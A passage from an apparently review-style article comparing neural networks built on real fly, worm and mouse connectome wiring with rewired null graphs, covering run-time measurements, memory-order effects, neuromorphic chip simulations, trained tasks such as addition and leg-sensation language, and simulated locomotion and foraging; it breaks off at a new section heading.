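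The comparison with five rewired graphs is the best evidence for a real difference in speed. The fly's wiring took 122.75 seconds with a standard deviation of 2.17, and the rewired graphs took 133.47 seconds with a standard deviation of 7.05. An 8.7% gap across 15 pairings is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But the machine could still have caused the gap, for example if it was less busy during all the runs with the fly's wiring. Dhiman does not report the hardware or the order of the runs.

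Higher activity is unlikely to explain the extra running time. Random starting weights removed nearly all of the naive random graph's excess activity, but its extra time after five updates stayed at about 57 seconds. The rewired graphs were slightly less active than the fly's wiring after five updates but still took longer to run.

The order of memory access fits the pattern better. The naive random graph replaces both neurons in almost every row of flyvis's list, so gathering and scattering may both jump around in memory. The degree-preserving swaps left most connections in place and exchanged only the targets of the rest, which would disrupt memory access much less. This could explain why the naive random graph slowed the computation more, but it remains a guess. All the neurons' activities for one stimulus take up only about 183 kilobytes, which many processors can keep in cache, where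 jumping around causes less delay.

Dhiman also attributes running time to implementation details, including the order of connections, memory locality (how close together in memory the program finds the numbers it needs) and how the program looks up shared parameters. Parameter lookup probably matters least here, since rewiring left the parameter tables unchanged. Dhiman calls the remaining time difference reproducible, and its direction was the same in every comparison, though its size varied. Dhiman does not treat the difference as evidence that the fly's topology has a computational advantage.

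### How much memory order can matter

Asudeh, Mahdipour Saravani and colleagues (2025), in *Is Sparse Matrix Reordering Effective for Sparse Matrix-Vector Multiplication?*, measured how the order of a matrix's rows and columns affects the speed of multiplying it by a vector, the same operation as computing W h in a recurrent network. They started with a matrix whose nonzero entries all lay near the diagonal. It had about 130,000 rows, close to the number of neurons in a fly's brain. They then renumbered its rows and columns at random, which did not change the number of multiplications. On a 64-core processor, the speed fell from 108 billion operations per second to 32 billion. The original order was close to ideal, so most networks would lose less speed.

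Merkel and colleagues tested reordering on graph neural networks, which pass information along the links of a graph. They compared 12 ways of numbering the nodes with random numbering. A method called Rabbit, which gives nearby numbers to nodes in the same densely connected group, made training an average of 1.25 times as fast on ordinary processors and 1.33 times as fast on graphics processors. The largest speedups were 2.19 and 2.43 times. Even the average speedups are larger than the 8.7% gap between the fly's wiring and Dhiman's rewired graphs.

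The team also counted cache misses, which occur when the processor needs a number that is not in the cache, for two of the graphs. The method with the best average speedup cut misses by 39% on the ordinary processor and 58% on the graphics processor, which supports the idea that memory access caused the difference in running time.

Reordering doesn't always help. Training was about 3% slower with nodes numbered by how many links they had than with nodes numbered randomly. Asudeh and colleagues tried several reordering methods on 559 matrices, and on a single core, every method except reverse Cuthill–McKee slowed down more than half of them. Reverse Cuthill–McKee, which moves nonzero entries towards the diagonal, still slowed down 8 matrices in an older test, *Performance Evaluation of Sparse Matrix Multiplication Kernels on Intel Xeon Phi* (2013). The original order is often already good,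 which may be true of flyvis too.

The benefit also depends on how a network trains. *Efficient GNN Training Through Structure-Aware Randomized Mini-Batching* (2025) reports that reordering cut the time to run a trained network by 12% on average, but training time by only 3%. Training used random subsets of nodes, which scattered memory access again. Flyvis updates all its neurons at every step, so it avoids this problem.

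### Separating memory order from topology

The simplest test is to renumber the fly network's neurons at random, shuffle the rows of its connection list, and time it again. The rows need shuffling because the program works through them in order. Every neuron keeps its partners, parameters and inputs, so the outputs should be the same apart from rounding. If the run then takes about 133 seconds instead of 123, memory order alone can produce a gap as large as the one Dhiman measured. The rewired graphs should be renumbered and shuffled too, because they also kept much of the original order. Any gap that remains once every graph is in random order must have another cause.

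But random numbering could hide a real advantage. If a graph has many tightly connected groups, a good numbering can place each group together in memory, but some graphs have no good numbering. A second test would apply the same reordering methods to each graph and compare their best times. If the fly's wiring is faster in this test, its topology probably allows a better memory layout on that machine.

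Researchers should also count arithmetic operations and memory transfers to check that the program does equal work for each graph. They can count cache misses with processor tools, as Merkel and colleagues did.

Timing each graph several times, in random order, on an otherwise idle machine keeps a temporary slowdown from counting against one graph. Asudeh and colleagues also fixed each thread to one processor core and turned off automatic changes in clock speed. They found that repeating a multiplication with the same input overstated its speed in real use, because the input stayed in the cache. Using each output as the next input gave more realistic times. A recurrent network already does this, so timing whole training updates is better than timing one repeated multiplication.

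### Fly wiring on neuromorphic chips

Activity affects running time much more on neuromorphic chips, which spread a network across many small cores and send messages between them only when neurons fire. Wang, Theilman and colleagues ran the whole-brain model by Shiu and colleagues on 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025). To vary activity without changing the graph, they made the connections too weak to influence firing and had every neuron fire at random at a chosen rate. The table shows how long one simulated second took on the chips and in Brian 2, a conventional simulator.

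| Average firing rate | Loihi 2 | Brian 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per second | 0.189 s | 10.13 s |
| 5 per second | 0.948 s | 10.66 s |
| 40 per second | 5.793 s | 13.99 s |

An 80-fold increase in firing made the simulation take 31 times as long on Loihi 2, but only 38% longer in Brian 2. In the simulated sugar-tasting experiment, where only about 0.3% of neurons were active, the run took 0.054 seconds on the Loihi 2 chips and 4.4 seconds in Brian 2.

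The wiring affects how many chips the model needs. Each core has only 128 kilobytes of memory for connections, while one neuron in the model receives 10,356 of them. In the team's first layout, a firing neuron sent one message to each core that held its targets, and that core stored the full list of connections. This took 20 chips, and the team had to limit each neuron to 4,096 inputs. In the second layout, inputs of equal strength to the same neuron shared a single entry in memory. No neuron needed more than 165 entries, and the complete model fitted on 12 chips. However, this layout required more messages, because a firing neuron had to signal each of its targets separately.

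In *FPGAFly*, Ye (2026) simulated the male fly's brain and nerve cord on one FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. The chip took an average of 86.83 milliseconds to simulate 100 milliseconds of activity while classifying images of handwritten digits. With the same wiring and an all-white image, it took 108.12 milliseconds.

The arrangement of the input mattered too. Ye made two test images in which 75% of the pixels were equally bright, but clustered the bright pixels in one image and spread them out in the other. The clustered version exceeded the 100-millisecond limit in 49 of 200 runs, and the spread-out version never did.

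Software design also made a large difference on this chip. A simple program would queue a separate record for each of a firing neuron's connections, which can number up to 11,200. Ye queued one record per firing neuron and looked up its connections only when the signal was due to arrive. This cut memory traffic by 54.5–57.9% and left the results bit-for-bit identical.

The timings from Wang and colleagues and from Ye compare machines, programs and levels of activity. Neither study ran rewired graphs, so the timings don't show that fly wiring runs faster than other wiring with equal activity.

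### When topology could claim a speed advantage

On an ordinary processor, one could fairly claim that a topology allows a better memory layout. Merkel and colleagues found some support for this in artificial graphs, all with 3 million nodes and 60 million links. The more often two neighbours of a node were also linked to each other, the more reordering sped up training, with a correlation above 0.91. Average degree made no consistent difference. The fly's visual wiring, with its small repeated circuits, may therefore be easier to lay out well than a random graph. But a regular lattice might be just as easy, so crediting the fly's specific connections would require a comparison with null graphs whose connections are equally short.

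Layout also matters on specialised chips. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) describes a model of a small piece of cortex running 22.7 times faster than real time on four chips, with the whole network held in the chips' own memory. Updating the neurons took the smallest share of the time, and the model benefited most from locality. A graph with tightly connected groups could need fewer messages between cores, at least in layouts like the first one Wang and colleagues tried, where a single message serves every target on a core.

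A topology could also save time on neuromorphic chips by solving a task with less firing. To show this, researchers would have to train the fly's wiring and the null graphs to the same accuracy, with equal tuning effort, and then compare their firing rates and running times. Low activity would not count as evidence if the network had not learned the task, since a network that never fires also has low activity.

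The most direct claim would be that the fly's wiring learns in fewer updates. Researchers could test this by training every graph to a fixed score on new examples and reporting both the number of updates and the total time. If the fly's wiring needed 20% fewer updates but each took 30% longer, total time would rise by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04).

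## Fly and mouse wiring trained on artificial tasks

Several groups have trained networks with biological wiring on tasks that no animal evolved to do, such as reading digits and adding numbers. They mostly compare accuracy at the end of training rather than the number of updates needed to reach a given score. An early example, *The structure dilemma in biological and artificial neural networks* (Pircher, Pircher and colleagues, 2021), built networks from the nervous system of a male *C. elegans* worm and from maps of links between human brain regions, then trained them to classify small images of handwritten digits and clothes.

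A 369-neuron network with the worm's wiring classified about 93% of the digits correctly. Connecting the same neurons at random worked about as well, and accuracies within each experiment differed by less than 5% across all the networks. Pircher and colleagues suggest that probably any structure can solve any problem if the network has enough capacity. Their random graphs were naive, the easiest kind to beat, so a biological advantage should have been easiest to see in this comparison. But digits are a poor test of wiring, because a linear classifier with no hidden neurons already gets about 92% of them right, which leaves little room for wiring to improve accuracy.

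### Adding numbers with the male fly's wiring

Cho and colleagues used a harder test and a stricter null graph. Their network has one trainable weight for each of the 25.6 million connections in the male fly map. The weights start at random values, and the network does not use the map's synapse counts or signs. The input and readout are fixed, so the network can learn only by changing these weights.

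For the sum 38 + 45, the program feeds a code for the digits into fixed groups of neurons and keeps this input on for 64 steps. Each possible answer from 0 to 100 has its own group of 32 neurons. The network is correct if the group for 83 is the most active over the last four steps. The team trained the network on 3,584 sums and tested it on 792 others. If 38 + 45 was in the test, 45 + 38 was not in the training data.

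They trained the same network on three degree-preserving rewired graphs.

| Graph | Test accuracy in each run | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Male fly map | 97.2%, 96.0%, 99.1%, 78.8% | 92.8% |
| Rewired graph 1 | 66.4%, 63.6%, 72.5%, 69.6% | 68.0% |
| Rewired graph 2 | 68.8%, 64.9% | 66.9% |
| Rewired graph 3 | 65.4%, 72.2% | 68.8% |

The fly's wiring averaged 92.77%, and the eight runs on rewired graphs averaged 67.93%. One fly run was much worse than the others, but it still beat the best rewired run by six points. With only three rewired graphs for comparison, the fly map's rank fraction can't be lower than 1/4. The size of the gap is more persuasive than the ranking, since the three rewired graphs were within two points of each other and the fly map was about 24 points above them.

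The rewired networks often missed the exact sum, but they had still learned to approximate it, since their wrong answers were off by only about 1.3 on average. Sums that require carrying a ten were no harder than the rest for either kind of graph (the fly map scored 93.0% on sums with a carry and 92.6% on the others). This suggests that the networks were not adding column by column, as children learn to do.

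Each run stopped after 100 passes through the training data, or earlier if the error on a separate validation set had not improved for 15 passes. Cho and colleagues do not report when the runs stopped, so it is unclear whether the rewired networks had reached their limit or were only learning more slowly.

### Describing touches on the legs

For the language task, the team trained new weights on the same wiring. The network receives signals through 2,837 of the fly's leg sensory neurons, divided into 24 channels (touch, taste, movement or pressure on each of six legs). It then receives a question and predicts the answer word by word from a 100-word vocabulary. In one example, the signals represent strong pressure on the right middle leg and then weak movement on the right front leg. The question is "What did I feel?", and the answer should include that the pressure came before the movement.

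The main test does not require the network to write this answer. The team presents the two events in both orders and measures how probable the network finds two ready-made descriptions, one for each order. Suppose it gives these log probabilities, where a number closer to zero means a more probable description:

| What the network felt | "Pressure before movement" | "Movement before pressure" |
|---|---|---|
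| Pressure first | −20 | −23 |
| Movement first | −21 | −22 |

The network fails this item because it scores the first description higher whatever its input. It would pass only if both correct pairings (−20 and −22) scored higher than both incorrect ones (−23 and −21). Randomly ordered scores would pass 16.7% of the time. The test used pairs of channels that had never occurred together in training.

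The network with the fly's wiring passed 61.59% of the items, and the networks with rewired graphs passed 44.17%. When each network received the leg signals from a different item, the fly-wired network's score on a subset of the test fell from 60.9% to 19.3%, close to chance, so it was using the leg signals and not just the wording.

These averages combine four placements of the neurons that receive words and produce answers:

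| Placement | Male fly map | Mean of four rewired graphs | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.4% | 44.9% | 26.4 |
| 2 | 57.3% | 41.0% | 16.3 |
| 3 | 61.5% | 46.1% | 15.4 |
| 4 | 56.3% | 44.7% | 11.6 |

The fly map beat all four rewired graphs at every placement. But Cho and colleagues developed the training settings at placement 1, where the gap is largest, and do not say which graph they used. The fly map scored 13 points higher there than its average at the other three placements, while the rewired graphs scored only one point higher. Tuning the settings on the fly's wiring would produce this pattern, but the placement may also just suit that wiring. Without placement 1, the fly map still leads by 14 points.

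The comparison with 20 rewired graphs also used placement 1. The fly map came first with 71.35%, and the best rewired graph scored 58.85%. The fly map averaged 58.3% at the other placements, slightly below that rewired graph's score, so it might not have come first at every placement. The team lists the settings for addition but doesn't explain how it chose them.

A second comparison, with a dense network, provides little evidence about the fly's wiring. The dense network had about the same number of weights but only 5,058 neurons, all connected to each other. It scored 8.7% on average, which is below chance. Such a score usually means that a network tends to output one description regardless of the input, as in the example above, so the dense network had barely learned the task. It had a thirty-third as many neurons as the fly network, but the team trained it with the same settings. Different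 settings might have worked much better.

The fly network's performance on the events was also uneven. In another test, the team changed one feature of a scene and checked whether the network chose the right description both before and after the change. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

| Feature changed | Male fly map | Rewired graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 59.4% | 4.7% |
| Strength | 46.4% | 13.0% |
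| Order of events | 26.6% | 16.4% |
| Speed | 4.2% | 0.5% |

The order result is surprisingly low, given that the main test is also about order. The main test may be easier because it puts every description into one fixed sentence form.

### What could produce the fly map's advantage

Rewiring cut the fly map's two-way links from 29.9% of connections to about 0.5%. It also shortened the average route from a leg sensory neuron to an output neuron, from 2.55 steps to 1.38. Either change could explain the advantage.

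The longer sensory route can't explain the result for addition, because the numbers enter through randomly chosen neurons, not the legs. It might matter for language, but it's hard to see how a delay of about one step would help. The network has to retain the sensory input for about 30 steps before it reaches the first word that differs between the two descriptions. On its own, a neuron in this model loses half its activity at every step, leaving about a billionth after 30 steps. The memory therefore has to circulate through loops of neurons.

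Two-way links are the shortest such loops, and theoretical work connects them to memory. *Complexity and dynamics of partially symmetric random neural networks* (2025) examines networks in which the two directions of a link tend to have similar strengths, and relates this similarity to the stable states in which a network could store information. Cho and colleagues started the two directions with independent random weights, so any similarity would have to develop during training. Memory also can't be the whole explanation, because the numbers in the addition task remain available to the network throughout.

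Overall feedback strength is a less likely cause, at least at the start of training. The team divided each weight by the square root of the receiving neuron's number of inputs, which should give the fly map and the rewired graphs a similar spectral radius before training. Communities of densely connected neurons could still be the cause, because rewiring would scatter the local circuits that process signals from each leg.

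*Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* summarises an earlier study in which Yad trained a model of the fly's compass circuit to hold a direction in memory. The model used 434 neurons from the male map and was trained for 2,000 updates. The real wiring had a median error of 1.7° and beat 24 of 30 degree-preserving rewired graphs, which is not enough to establish an advantage (p = 0.23). On a second task, updating the direction as the fly turns, all 30 rewired graphs did better than the real wiring when the turning signal reached all its input neurons equally.

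Yad also tested two-way links directly. Moving a tenth of the circuit's connections raised the error to 13.4° if they were one-way links, but only to 2.0° if they were two-way links. The difference arose because moving the one-way links also changed the total strength of the pathways between groups of cells, so it isn't evidence that one-way links matter more for memory.

### Colour, shape and number in three steps

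Random wiring performed best in a study of vision. Sales-Pardo, working with Eudald Correig-Fraga and Roger Guimerà, connected a model of the fly's eye to the FlyWire map and trained it on three tasks: telling blue shapes from yellow ones, telling circles from stars, and judging whether an image contained more blue or yellow dots. In the main experiments, each connection's weight was its synapse count times a trainable gain between −1 and 1, so training could weaken a connection or reverse its sign but couldn't make it stronger than its synapse count.

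The image activates the photoreceptors once, and the signals then travel for three steps. The decision depends on a single number, the average activity of the Kenyon cells, which are neurons in a memory centre called the mushroom body.

The team compared the fly's wiring with four randomised versions:

- The unconstrained graph keeps each neuron's number of outgoing connections but chooses the targets at random, which makes the connections much longer.
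- The pruned graph starts from the unconstrained one and removes connections until their total length matches the fly's.
- The distance-matched graph shuffles synapses among pairs of neurons that are about equally far apart.
- The count-shuffled graph keeps all the fly's connections and only redistributes each neuron's synapse counts among partners at similar distances.

| Wiring | Colour | Shape | Number |
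|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Near 100% | About 70% | Better than the fly |
| Pruned | Near 100% | About 70% | Better than the fly |
| Fly | Near 100% | 64% | 64–85%, depending on the ratio |
| Distance-matched | Near 100% | Slightly below the fly | Slightly below the fly |
| Count-shuffled | Near 100% | Slightly below the fly | Slightly below the fly |

Every network solved the colour task, so its results don't show whether wiring matters. The network with the fly's wiring was 92% accurate even before training, probably because blue and yellow activate different photoreceptors. Guessing would score 50% on all three tasks, so 64% on shapes is a weak result. On the number task, the fly-wired network scored 64% when one colour had 1.5 times as many dots as the other, and 85% when it had five times as many. Real flies also find larger ratios easier. The two colours covered equal areas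 in these images, so the network could not solve the task by comparing the areas of blue and yellow.

The team concludes that the fly's wiring is the most accurate for its total wiring length. The pruned graph is an exception, because it did better with the same total length, though its connections are less realistic, being fewer and longer. The team measured length between cell bodies, which is only a rough guide to how much wire a connection needs, because insect cell bodies lie around the edge of the brain, away from most synapses.

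The small advantage over the last two graphs is also uncertain. The team made only one graph of each kind, and the scores of the 20 rewired graphs in Cho and colleagues' study differed by up to 22 points on the language task. The distance-matched graph does not preserve each neuron's number of partners either, so the fly's highly connected neurons might explain why its wiring did better.

### Does faster spread explain the gaps?

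Sales-Pardo and co-authors suggest that random wiring did better because signals spread through it faster. In the unconstrained and pruned graphs, nearly all neurons, including the Kenyon cells, were active by the second step. In the fly's wiring and the two graphs closest to it, activity moved more gradually from the eye into the rest of the brain.

The model's design makes this plausible. Neurons keep nothing from one step to the next, and the image arrives only at the start. The readout therefore receives only signals that have travelled from the eye to a Kenyon cell along exactly three connections. Most Kenyon cells mainly process smells, so the fly's wiring probably has few such routes, whereas random wiring creates them throughout the network. Each extra route gives training more gains to adjust.

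But speed can't explain why the fly's wiring beat the count-shuffled graph, because both have the same connections, so a signal can reach the same neurons in the same number of steps. The gap must come from the synapse counts, which limit how strong each connection can become, or from chance.

Running the networks for longer would directly test whether random wiring performs better only because signals arrive sooner. If so, its advantage should shrink once signals have had time to arrive through the fly's wiring too. The team also tried between two and six steps, but the main paper reports accuracies only for three.

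The split between training and test images may also explain the results on the shape task. According to the methods section, the team trained the networks on shapes in the left half of the image and tested them on shapes in the right half. Random wiring mixes signals from both halves within a step, so what a network learns on the left may transfer more easily to the right. The fly's wiring keeps signals from neighbouring parts of the image together for longer. Unlike flyvis, this model does not share weights between columns, so it has no built-in way to apply what it learned about one part of the image to another.

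### Starting weights from the mouse cortex

In *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases*, Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues (2026) used MICrONS, a dataset that combines recordings of neurons in a mouse's visual cortex with a map of the same tissue. Their main networks had 312 units, one for each recorded neuron in a small region. They let every unit connect to every other, so the map did not act as a mask.

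Instead, the team used the recordings to set the starting weights. They drew random positive weights and multiplied each one by two measures of how closely the activity of the two neurons it connects had matched while the mouse watched videos. They then scaled the weight matrix to a spectral radius of 0.95. The comparison networks started from orthogonal weights, a standard random choice that includes positive and negative values.

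The networks learned three short tasks. In one trial of the goal task, the network is given a goal that is up and to the right. After a delay, it has to choose between moving left and right, and the correct choice is right. The other two tasks were judging the direction of a noisy signal and responding to one cue but not another. The table shows average accuracy over 20 runs for networks that all used the neurons' real positions and the same type of penalty on long connections.

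| Starting weights | Goal task | Noisy signal | Respond or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | 62.8% | 81.2% | 93.9% |
| From recorded activity | 91.7% | 86.5% | 94.8% |
| From recorded activity, permuted | 95.0% | 86.6% | 95.1% |
| From recorded activity, values resampled | 65.1% | About 50% | About 50% |

Weights derived from recorded activity helped most on the goal task. Shuffling them across neurons made no significant difference on any task. Resampling them (replacing each weight with a random draw from the same overall distribution) removed the benefit and left the networks performing at chance on two tasks.

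These two results are hard to reconcile if permuting means shuffling the weights one by one, because both procedures would then place the same kinds of values at random and should work about equally well. The team may instead have permuted whole neurons, moving each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights together. This would keep the pattern of weights intact and change only the neurons' positions in space. Shakiba and colleagues' description of the permutation fits either reading, but the failure of resampling makes the second more likely. In that case, the permutation shows only that the weights don't need to match the neurons' positions, not that the pattern among the weights is unimportant.

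Resampling may also have weakened the network's feedback. With a spectral radius of 0.95, about 60% of a signal remains after ten steps (0.95¹⁰). If resampling lowered the radius to 0.7, for example, less than 3% would remain, leaving the network with little memory of earlier inputs. The team scaled the original weights to a spectral radius of 0.95 but does not say whether it rescaled the resampled ones. *Cortical Machinery as a Design Principle for RNNs* (Dehghani, 2026), a commentary by the study's senior author, takes the drop as evidence that the recorded weights contain useful structure beyond their overall distribution. That may be right, but a resampled matrix with the same spectral radius would be a better test.

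The standard starting weights were also a weak baseline. A plain network that started from them scored about 50% on the task of responding to one cue but not another, even though the task only requires remembering one of two cues for a short time. The training settings probably lowered its score, because training penalized large weights in every network, and orthogonal weights in a network of this size are roughly 15 times as large on average as the ones based on recordings.

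The same problem affects another test, in which the team allowed only positive weights. Networks with standard orthogonal starting weights fell to chance, while those with weights from recordings still did well. But about half of orthogonal weights are negative, so the constraint disrupted the standard networks from the start. Random positive weights with the same spectral radius would have been a fairer comparison.

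The starting weights come from recorded activity, not from synapses, so these results are not evidence about wiring. The measured synapses were used only in an optional penalty that pushed the network towards the real circuit's distribution of communicability, a measure of how easily signals can pass between two neurons along all possible routes. With orthogonal starting weights, networks trained with this penalty stayed at about 50% on two of the three tasks. Dehghani agrees that the most useful biological ingredient was the recorded activity, not the anatomical map.

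### Why the studies disagree

The result from Cho and colleagues does not contradict the earlier comparison, in which flyvis and its rewired versions tied. That comparison stopped after ten updates, before any network appeared to have learned the task, and its rewiring left most of the original connections in place. Cho and colleagues trained for up to about 2,800 updates on addition and probably several hundred on language, and their rewired graphs kept only 0.6% of the original connections. They also gave every connection its own weight, so rewiring could not disrupt shared connection strengths as it did in flyvis.

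It's harder to reconcile their result with the success of random wiring in the vision study. In both studies, randomising the connections shortened signals' route from the senses to the readout. The addition network ran for 64 steps and the language network for even longer, so a shorter route saved them little time. The vision network ran for only three steps, so a signal that needed a fourth could not affect the output. The fly's longer routes may therefore be a handicap only when the network has very few steps. However, the studies also used different null graphs. The unconstrained graph in the vision study did not preserve each neuron's number of inputs, which could have helped it in some other way.

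Running the vision task for longer on degree-preserving graphs would distinguish between these explanations. For addition and language, Cho and colleagues propose null graphs that also keep the fly's two-way links, its communities or its sensory routes. Two-way links are the obvious feature to test first, because they differ by a factor of almost 60 and could affect both tasks.

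## Fly wiring as a controller for simulated bodies and robots

A network that controls a body partly determines its own inputs. When a simulated fly turns, its eyes, antennae and legs send different signals a moment later, so one bad command can lead to another. Controlling a body is also much closer to what a fly's brain evolved to do than adding numbers is, so a benefit of its wiring might be easier to find here. Some studies report a large advantage from the wiring and others report none, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in how signals enter and leave the network.

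### How FlyGM works

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, built a controller called FlyGM on the FlyWire brain map and trained it to make a simulated fly walk, turn and fly. Each neuron's state is a list of 32 numbers instead of a single activity level. To choose an action while walking, the program does the following:

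1. A trained encoder compresses 1,253 measurements (joint angles, forces, touch, images from both eyes and the path the fly should follow) into 32 numbers. Every neuron that brings signals into the brain receives the same 32.
2. Signals pass along the map's connections. Each neuron adds up the states of the neurons that contact it, multiplied by the synapse counts and a plus or minus sign. Ten excitatory synapses from a neuron at 0.5 and four inhibitory ones from a neuron at 1 give 10 × 0.5 − 4 × 1 = 1. Training never changes these weights.
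3. A small trained network, the same for every neuron, converts this sum into the neuron's new state. It also receives a trained list of numbers specific to that neuron, its descriptor, which stands in for unmeasured physiology such as excitability.
4. A trained decoder converts the states of the brain's output neurons into 59 commands for the joints and the grip of the feet.

FlyWire's map does not include the nerve cord, which contains the leg motor neurons. The decoder therefore has to perform the nerve cord's function as well as translate the brain's output.

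FlyGM trains in two stages. It first imitates an expert, an ordinary neural network that can already control the simulated body. The loss measures how much FlyGM's choice of actions differs from the expert's in the same situation. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, FlyGM tries slightly varied actions, and training makes those that earn more reward than expected more likely.

### How much of the lead is topology

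Jin and colleagues trained a degree-preserving rewired graph, a naive random graph and a standard layered network in the same way. They measured error as the angle between the fly's orientation and its target. In the hardest test, the fly had to walk at 3 cm per second while turning at 7 radians (about 400°) per second. FlyGM's error was 8.29°, compared with 13.55° for the rewired graph, 13.90° for the standard network and 125.36° for the random graph.

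But FlyGM used signed synapse counts, while every connection in the rewired and random graphs had a weight of 1. The team also trained versions of FlyGM with equal weights, which allow a fairer comparison:

| Graph | Weights | Descriptors | Straight, 2 cm/s | Straight, 3 cm/s | Moderate turn | Hardest turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | Signed counts | One per neuron | 4.96° | 5.57° | 6.36° | 8.29° |
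| Fly | Equal | One per neuron | 4.91° | 5.90° | 6.93° | 11.00° |
| Fly | Equal | Shared within classes | 4.75° | 6.61° | 8.65° | 13.43° |
| Fly | Equal | None | 5.00° | 6.59° | 8.52° | 13.23° |
| Rewired | Equal | One per neuron | 7.84° | 7.77° | 9.72° | 13.55° |
| Random | Equal | One per neuron | 12.11° | 11.33° | 17.45° | 125.36° |

On the hardest turn, giving the fly's wiring equal weights reduces its advantage over the rewired graph from 5.26° to 2.55°. Topology can therefore account for about half of that gap, and the synapse counts and signs for the rest. In the easier tests, topology accounts for most or all of the gap (e.g. 2.79° of 3.36° on the moderate turn).

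Jin and colleagues conclude that the connectome's structural advantage grows with the difficulty of the task, but it doesn't when the weights are equal. In that case, the connectome's lead is 2.93° and 1.87° when walking straight, 2.79° on the moderate turn and 2.55° on the hardest. The benefit of the signed counts does grow with difficulty, though they make almost no difference at 2 cm per second.

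Without its own descriptors, the equally weighted fly graph does about as well on the hardest turn as the rewired graph that kept them. The differences of 0.12° and 0.32° are well within the rewired graph's standard deviation of 0.69°. In the other tests, the fly graph still leads by about 1° to 3° even without descriptors, which is good evidence that something in its topology helps. The comparison would be clearer with two missing controls, a rewired graph with signed counts and one without descriptors. Signed counts might help a rewired graph just as much.

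The size of the topological advantage is also uncertain because Jin and colleagues do not report how many swaps they made or how many rewired graphs they trained. If they trained only one, the spread they report reflects repeated runs on that graph alone.

The random graph's error of 125° probably means that the fly fell over rather than steered badly. The team also tried a spiking network, which had an error of 125.73° on the same turn, and they say it fell as soon as it started to walk. The standard network is a weak baseline too. It uses less computation and memory per step than FlyGM, and it seems to compress its input to 32 numbers, as FlyGM does. The expert that taught them both is a standard network without this bottleneck.

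### The sign of glutamate

Jin and colleagues treat glutamate as excitatory, as it usually is in mammals, but in the fly's brain it is usually inhibitory. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, note that about a third of the local neurons in the fly's first smell centre release glutamate and inhibit their targets. FlyGM also treats histamine as excitatory, although fly photoreceptors use it to inhibit the cells they connect to. Flyvis, by contrast, gives those connections a negative sign.

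Training may be able to correct such mistakes. A state of −0.5 sent through an excitatory connection has the same effect as +0.5 sent through an inhibitory one, so a glutamate neuron could act as an inhibitor if its state changed sign. Descriptors would let training do this for individual neurons. But FlyGM with signed counts and no descriptors reached 9.17° on the hardest turn, so correct signs may not matter much for this controller. Retraining it with corrected signs would settle the question.

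Whether a synapse is modeled as excitatory or inhibitory matters more when the model cannot compensate for errors through training. Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, simulated the fly's leg circuits with untrained weights and treated glutamate as inhibitory. When they treated it as excitatory in an earlier set of simulations, the real wiring lost its advantage over null graphs that preserved connections between groups of neurons with the same developmental origin.

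### Evolving foragers on real and rewired wiring

Park asked whether the fly's wiring is a better starting point for evolution than a rewired version, and found that it depends on what happens to the connections at the network's edges. The simulated animals forage in a square with 24 scented patches. Their brains are a compressed version of FlyWire, with 512 groups of neurons and 1,000 Kenyon cells. Signals leave through descending neurons, which in a fly carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord.

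Each type of wiring had its own population of 512 animals, which evolved for 600 generations. Animals gained 0.04 fitness points for each bite of food, and also gained points for surviving. Fitter animals had more offspring, and random mutations changed connection strengths, cell properties and readouts. Park repeated this with ten seeds in four environments, with and without a hunting predator and toxic patches.

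Park first made two standard null graphs, one by degree-preserving swaps and the other by a column shuffle, which keeps each group's number of outgoing connections but randomizes their targets. Park then applied both methods again, but only to the interior, leaving every connection out of a sensory group or into a descending group unchanged.

| Null graph | Smell output that goes straight to descending groups | Fly wiring's fitness minus the null graph's |
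|---|---|---|
| Column shuffle | 10.7% | −0.22 |
| Degree-preserving swaps | 10.6% | −0.20 |
| Interior swaps only | 0.010% | +0.002 |
| Interior shuffle only | 0.011% | −0.074 |

In the fly's wiring, only 0.012% of the smell neurons' output goes directly to descending groups, and a signal typically crosses three synapses to reach them. About a tenth of the groups in the model are descending, so random rewiring sends about a tenth of the smell output directly to them. The standard null graphs therefore gave the simulated animals a reflex that the fly almost entirely lacks. Animals with these graphs outperformed those with the fly's wiring by the equivalent of about five bites of food. The difference nearly disappeared when the null graphs kept the fly's boundary connections.

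Park then tested the shortcut by adding it to the fly's wiring. Each swap took one connection from a smell group to a group X and another from a group Y to a descending group, and exchanged their targets, so that the smell group connected straight to the descending group. The swaps raised fitness by 0.44, and all ten seeds improved. The animals also came to rely on smell much more, since blocking it now lowered fitness by 0.99 points instead of 0.15.

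A further control rotated the targets of three boundary connections of the same kinds without creating shortcuts. The smell signal now went to the interior, and an interior group took over the connection to the descending group. Fitness stayed within 0.01 of that of the unmodified wiring, while the shortcut version scored 0.60 higher than this control. This is strong evidence that the direct connections caused the benefit.

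The environments suggest why the reflex was useful. Without toxic patches, 18 of the 24 patches were food, so approaching almost any smell was beneficial, and the standard null graphs led by 0.31 to 0.62. With toxic patches, one bad bite cancelled the gain from six good ones, and the lead was much smaller or absent. The odours were also reassigned each lifetime, so the animals would have had to learn which ones to avoid, and Park found no sign that any did.

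The evidence for a tie with the interior null graphs is limited. Park counted differences below 0.10 as equivalent but chose that threshold after the first results were known, and the interior shuffle only just met it. Fitness averaged over the whole run, the main measure planned in advance, showed no detectable difference between the fly's wiring and any null graph, including those with shortcuts. The fly wiring's advantage over the graphs with shortcuts appeared only late in evolution.

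The same rewiring can also remove shortcuts. In the fly's wiring, 38% of the output from the model's visual inputs goes directly to descending groups, but only 11–13% does after standard rewiring. These null graphs might have performed worse than the fly's wiring in a task that rewarded quick reactions to sight instead of smell.

### Why the placement of inputs and outputs matters

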